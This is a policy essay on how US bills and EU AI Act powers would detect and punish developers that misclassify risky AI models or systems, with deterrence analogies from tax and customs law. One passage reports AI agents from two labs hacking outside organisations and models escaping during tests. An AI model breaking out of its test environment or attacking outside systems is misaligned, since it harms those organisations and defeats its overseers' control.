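Prior approval goes further than a presumption, because the developer can't proceed until someone else decides. The United States had something close to it in 2026, though no law required it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says OpenAI limited a model launch to a few trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

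Three proposals in Congress would put federal oversight into law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests and who decides:

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
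|---|---|---|---|
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised House proposal | New Senate bill | Discussion draft |
| Who tests? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What does release depend on? | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a model | Approval before release | Meeting government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a model |

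The earlier version of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer counts the operations. It also sets and applies the thresholds for deciding whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, under minimum requirements set by a Commerce Department official. Crossing the compute threshold therefore obliges the developer to assess the model for such capabilities, but doesn't create a presumption that the model is dangerous. The largest developers must also hire a licensed verifier to review the assessment at least every six months.

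The verifier has a strong reason to be careful, because it can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection. It can keep the licence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. But the developer picks the verifier, and may prefer one with a reputation for leniency.

The July text divides companies by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs, and a "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in costs. Affiliates count together, so a company couldn't lower its tier by splitting up. But because a developer must meet both thresholds, a lab that spent $12 billion of its investors' money on a model for internal use, and sold nothing, would fall into neither category.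 It wouldn't need a safety framework, an annual audit or a verifier, even if its model were the most dangerous in the country.

The registration rule has a similar gap. Large developers must file their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but they don't have to list their models or the compute used to train them. The official may raise the thresholds by regulation but can't lower them, so the law couldn't easily be adapted if dangerous abilities became cheaper to train. Each violation of the transparency rules would cost up to $1 million, and every day would count as a new violation. This would deter developers much more than California's fine, since a developer that gained $20 million from a false report could lose it all in 20 days.

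Some of these details may have changed in the revised version of the bill. Targeted News Service reported that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two original sponsors, published a summary of that version on 19 November.

MONITOR, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, takes the final decision away from the developer. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, but they don't say who first decides whether a model is advanced enough to need a licence. If the developer does, self-classification has only moved to an earlier stage. A company could call a new model a minor update of an approved one. The July version of FRONTIER at least directs the Commerce Department to define which modifications are substantial.

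SAFE relies least on the developer's word. Government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, so a developer couldn't avoid the tests by never selling the model. The drawback is that most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

Any approval scheme depends on having enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement to pass tests before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to keep up. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the July bill, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Testing frontier models looks manageable. If five labs each released six models a year and a team needed eight weeks per model, five teams could test them all. Testing 10,000 hiring and credit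 products in a year would take nearly 200 teams, even at one week per product, so most of those developers will keep classifying their own systems, whichever tier the law presumes.

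## How can a regulator find and punish a wrong classification?

A regulator can find a wrong classification by comparing a company's declaration with evidence the company doesn't control, such as an independent test or an employee's account. Punishing the company is harder, especially if the law requires proof of intent. The EU has had wide powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its first known inquiries concern safety, security and copyright, and no company appears to have paid a fine yet.

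### From a first signal to a fine

Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, tells customers that it used 9 × 10^24, and never notifies the European Commission. The case would go to the Commission's AI Office, which has sole authority to enforce the rules on models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

A regulator might first learn of a wrong classification from an engineer who saw the training logs. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to a provider report anonymously, attach documents and answer follow-up questions. A company that builds products on the model can also complain, but only about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The duty to notify is outside that range, in Article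 52, but a developer that wrongly stays out of the top tier also neglects the duties in Article 55, and its customers could complain about that.

The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also alert the Commission. An alert requires a simple majority and may lead the Commission to request information or designate the model as a systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

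The AI Office would then request the training records under Article 91. The false figure in the developer's sales material may not have broken the AI Act, but repeating it in reply to a formal request would. *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* requires the request to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

If the records don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the European Commission test the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand the model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing, so the developer can't easily adapt the model to the tests. Outside experts may run the tests after the Commission checks their business ties to the developer over at least the previous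 year.

Tests of the finished model wouldn't prove how much compute the developer used. The weights show the number of parameters but not how many tokens the developer trained on. The Commission would still need training logs or a cloud company's bills, but Article 91 only lets it request information from the model's provider.

If the logs confirm 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the model belonged in the top tier all along. The Commission can require the developer to comply, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. A recall does little once thousands of people have downloaded the model's weights.

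Before fining a developer, the Commission sends it preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, that period starts when the breach ends, so a developer can still be fined after leaving its model in the wrong tier for six years. Each formal step restarts the period, up to a total of ten years plus any time the Commission's decision is before a court.

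### Separate powers over systems

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, under rules that the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The rules make exceptions for areas such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

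If Google sold a CV-ranking tool built on Gemini, the AI Office would supervise it, but if a start-up built the same tool, a national authority would. The tools could therefore get different scrutiny even if both companies called them "preparatory".

| | General-purpose models | Systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | Articles 75 and 75a to 75d |
| Information | Formal requests | Voluntary requests or binding decisions |
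| Investigation | Access to the model, weights and source code | Access to the system, plus inspections of EU premises, records and staff interviews |
| Orders | Comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Comply by a deadline, or withdraw or recall the system |
| Usual maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | The same for large companies, plus daily penalties |

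Companies that resist an investigation or ignore a decision face daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day, more than three times the upper estimate of the cost of compliance for one high-risk system. The AI Office can also recover the full cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

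A regulator can't yet use these powers against a provider that misuses the Article 6(3) filter, because the high-risk duties start in December 2027. After that, the AI Office can use Article 75c to fine a company for breaching any applicable provision, including those missing from the Act's general list of fines. This power appears to cover the duty to register an exempted system. The AI Office might therefore be able to fine a careless provider without proving the intent that Article 80(7) requires, although a court could decide that Article 80(7) prevails because it is the narrower rule.

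### The first uses

The Commission was already discussing that summer's hacking incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers began, according to ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission first used the powers in late August. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release.

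It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the required summary of their training data. The reported topics did not include whether a model was in the right tier.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but didn't name the companies.

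Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg had reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission can investigate before it opens proceedings, so reports of an investigation are consistent with the spokesperson's statement.

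The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and the models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The dispute resembles a classification case because the companies' duties depend on whether a test counts as research or as part of supplying a commercial model. If the exemption covers such tests, the AI Office will have much less power over models that developers use only internally.

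### Who is ready to enforce?

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, and many countries were late to prepare. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the European Commission of their single contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. More may have done so since. As enforcement began, the Commission was still reminding member states to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

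A national authority that suspects one of the AI Office's systems can formally ask the office to assess it, and the office must say within four months whether it will act. The request has to go through the contact point, so the authority can't make it if the contact point is missing.

The AI Office has limited capacity too. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism of the pace and funding of enforcement.

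Critics have also complained that the EU learned of an OpenAI incident from a company blog post. If they meant the Hugging Face hack, the criticism may be too harsh, because Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of it under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI published the post before notifying the EU. In either case, the EU relied on the company to disclose the incident.

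### Ways to improve detection

In the simple deterrence model, a regulator can make low classification less profitable by raising the chance of detection or the penalty. Some instruments mainly do one of these, and others mainly prevent honest mistakes:

| Instrument | Effect on detection | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Raise it for every company in the pool | None |
| Public register | Raises it if outsiders can spot weak claims | None |
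| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Raise it most for secrets that many employees know | None |
| Advance rulings | Create a description to compare with the product | Make ignorance harder to plead |
| Safe harbour | Raises it if disclosure is a condition | Lowers it for honest error |
| Back liability | None | Removes the saving |
| Personal liability | May lead managers to check more | Adds a risk the company can't fully absorb |

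Kleven and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority chose at random for thorough audits. They found almost no tax evasion on income that employers and banks reported separately, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. After being audited, people declared more of this self-reported income. An AI provider's risk tier is similar to self-reported income because usually nobody else reports it.

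Suppose 1,000 products use the Article 6(3) filter and an authority examines 50 at random each year. A provider's yearly chance of an audit is then 5%, above the break-even chance of about 2.7% for a €15 million fine. If fines were usually a tenth of that, 5% would be far too low. The authority could also use the audits to estimate how common misclassification is. If ten of the 50 products were in the wrong tier, the true share would probably be between 11% and 33%. But sampling only from the register would miss providers that never registered, so the authority should also choose some products from online shops and trade fairs.

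**Public registers.** American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a public register, usually within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials and had met the deadline for 41%, and the government had not fined anyone. The register made it easy for three academics to find the missing results, but that wasn't enough to make sponsors comply. The EU's register of exempted AI systems is less useful for such checks because it no longer includes the provider's reasons for the exemption.

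Rewarding whistleblowers seems to matter, as well as protecting them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In health care, where employees can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases. In industries that don't sell to the government, where such claims are generally unavailable, they exposed 14%. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

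Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) explains that EU protection from retaliation for people who report breaches of the AI Act starts on 2 August 2026. The EU doesn't pay them, though. An engineer at a leading developer may own shares worth far more than a year's salary, and protection from dismissal doesn't make up for losing that money if the report ruins the company. A reward of 10% of a €300 million fine would be €30 million. Rewards would probably help most with false compute figures, which many employees know about, and less at a start-up where the two founders wrote the assessment themselves.

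**Advance rulings.** An importer can ask an EU customs authority for a binding ruling on a product's tariff category, which is valid across the EU for three years. Until 2016, importers could ignore a ruling they disliked. Now the ruling binds importers as well as customs authorities, and importers must cite it when they declare the goods. Customs officers can then compare the goods with the description in the ruling. The system gives importers certainty, but there is little evidence on how far it has reduced misclassification.

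An AI authority could make its rulings binding too, so that a provider that asked about its CV tool couldn't ignore an answer it disliked. This would discourage some providers from asking, unless the law also required them to get a ruling for the most doubtful uses.

### Ways to change the penalty

**Safe harbours.** The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find their own violation, disclose it within 21 days and correct it, but it can still collect the money they saved by breaking the rules. Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Well-run companies may be more likely to report themselves, but the policy still gave the agency information it would otherwise have had to look for. The Section 530 safe harbour gave the authorities much less information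 because it didn't require employers to admit an error.

For AI, the protection should end once the provider knows that an investigation has begun. Otherwise a provider that knew its classification was wrong could wait to report the mistake until it learned of an investigation.

**Back liability.** Since 2017, British public bodies have had to decide whether contractors who work through their own companies should pay tax like employees. A body that gets this wrong owes the unpaid tax, regardless of intent. The National Audit Office reported in 2022 that central government bodies owed, or expected to owe, £263 million for these errors in 2020–21. Some of these bodies had used the tax authority's own online tool to classify their contractors.

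The rule let the tax authority recover money without having to argue about motive, but it also led to overcharging, because the authority couldn't deduct tax that the contractors had already paid. The government changed this in 2024. Before Britain extended the rule to larger private companies in 2021, several banks stopped hiring such contractors. AI providers might react similarly to strict back liability, by putting harmless products in the higher tier or keeping them out of the EU.

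Back liability is also harder to calculate for AI than for tax. Unpaid tax is a sum of money, but a provider can't go back and supervise a hiring tool that has already rejected 10,000 people. An authority could charge the provider the estimated cost of the compliance work it skipped, make it do that work now, and require a review of past decisions where records still exist.

A law can make executives personally liable for what their companies report. After a series of accounting scandals, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The first chief executive tried under this rule, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty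 to taking part in the fraud.

A milder provision of the same law has been easier to apply. It lets the authorities recover bonuses from executives when misconduct forces their company to correct its accounts, even if the executives themselves did nothing wrong. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million under this provision.

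The EU could require a senior manager to sign the assessment behind each use of the Article 6(3) filter. This would matter most at small companies, where the maximum fine may be less than the cost of compliance. The signer should control the product and its budget, because otherwise a company could assign the risk to a junior compliance officer.

### Should only intent be punished?

If authorities can fine only providers that meant to evade the rules, a fine won't ruin a small company that misreads a vague exception. The company can also ask for help without worrying that authorities will later hold the question against it. These are good reasons for leniency while the Commission's guidelines are still a draft and experts disagree about many cases.

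A provider that lies about its classification will usually claim it made a mistake. Suppose an authority detects 10% of deliberate misclassifications and can prove intent in one out of five of those cases. The chance of a fine is then 2%, so the expected cost of a €15 million fine is €300,000, which is less than the €400,000 saved by misclassifying. If the authority only had to prove carelessness, and could do so in four out of five detected cases, the chance would be 8%, and any fine above €5 million would outweigh the saving on average.

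An intent rule also gives providers a reason not to learn what their products do, because a provider that never asks its engineers will have no emails showing it knew the classification was wrong. Under a carelessness rule, the lack of a serious assessment would itself be evidence against the provider.

Carelessness is hard to define when the law is new. An authority could treat a provider as careful if the provider followed the Commission's guidelines, tested the product and recorded its reasons honestly, even if a court later disagreed with its classification.

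### The case for graduated penalties

Penalties can vary with the degree of fault. American customs law, which applied to Ford's vans, has three levels of fault for false declarations that reduce the duty owed. The maximum penalty is twice the lost duties for negligence, four times the lost duties for gross negligence, and the full value of the goods for fraud. The importer also owes the missing duties, whether or not the government imposes a penalty.

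The government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence. For negligence, it only has to prove that the declaration was false, and the importer then has to show that it took reasonable care. An authority that can't prove an importer lied can therefore still impose a smaller penalty. An importer that reports a false declaration before it knows of an investigation generally owes only the duties and interest, unless it committed fraud.

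A similar scale for AI might look like this, using the €400,000 estimate of skipped work and otherwise invented amounts:

| Provider's conduct | Total payment if caught or disclosed | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Careful mistake that the provider reports itself | €400,000 of skipped work | No penalty beyond the saving |
| Careless classification | €400,000 plus a €1.2 million fine | 25% |
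| Deliberate misclassification | €400,000 plus a €15 million fine | 2.6% |

The gap between the first two rows gives a provider that finds its own mistake a reason to report it. If every error brought the maximum fine, the provider would do better to stay quiet. Authorities may also hesitate to impose a fine that seems disproportionate, and a €1.2 million fine that they impose regularly deters more than a €15 million fine that they never impose.

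The EU already has parts of such a scale. The Act allows national penalty rules to include warnings and other non-monetary measures, and authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when setting a fine. But the 2026 amendments extended the lower fine caps for small and medium-sized businesses to somewhat larger companies. For a company with €150 million in turnover, the usual maximum falls from €15 million to €4.5 million, so the chance of detection needed to cancel out a €400,000 saving rises from 2.7% to about 9%.

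The main objection to graduated penalties is that they encourage bargaining. A company that lied can offer to accept a finding of carelessness, and an authority with few staff will be tempted to agree. Ford's penalty was about equal to the lost duties, well below even the maximum for negligence. Publishing each decision with its reasons would make lenient settlements easier to notice. The AI Office already must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments for the systems it supervises, including the company's name and any penalty.
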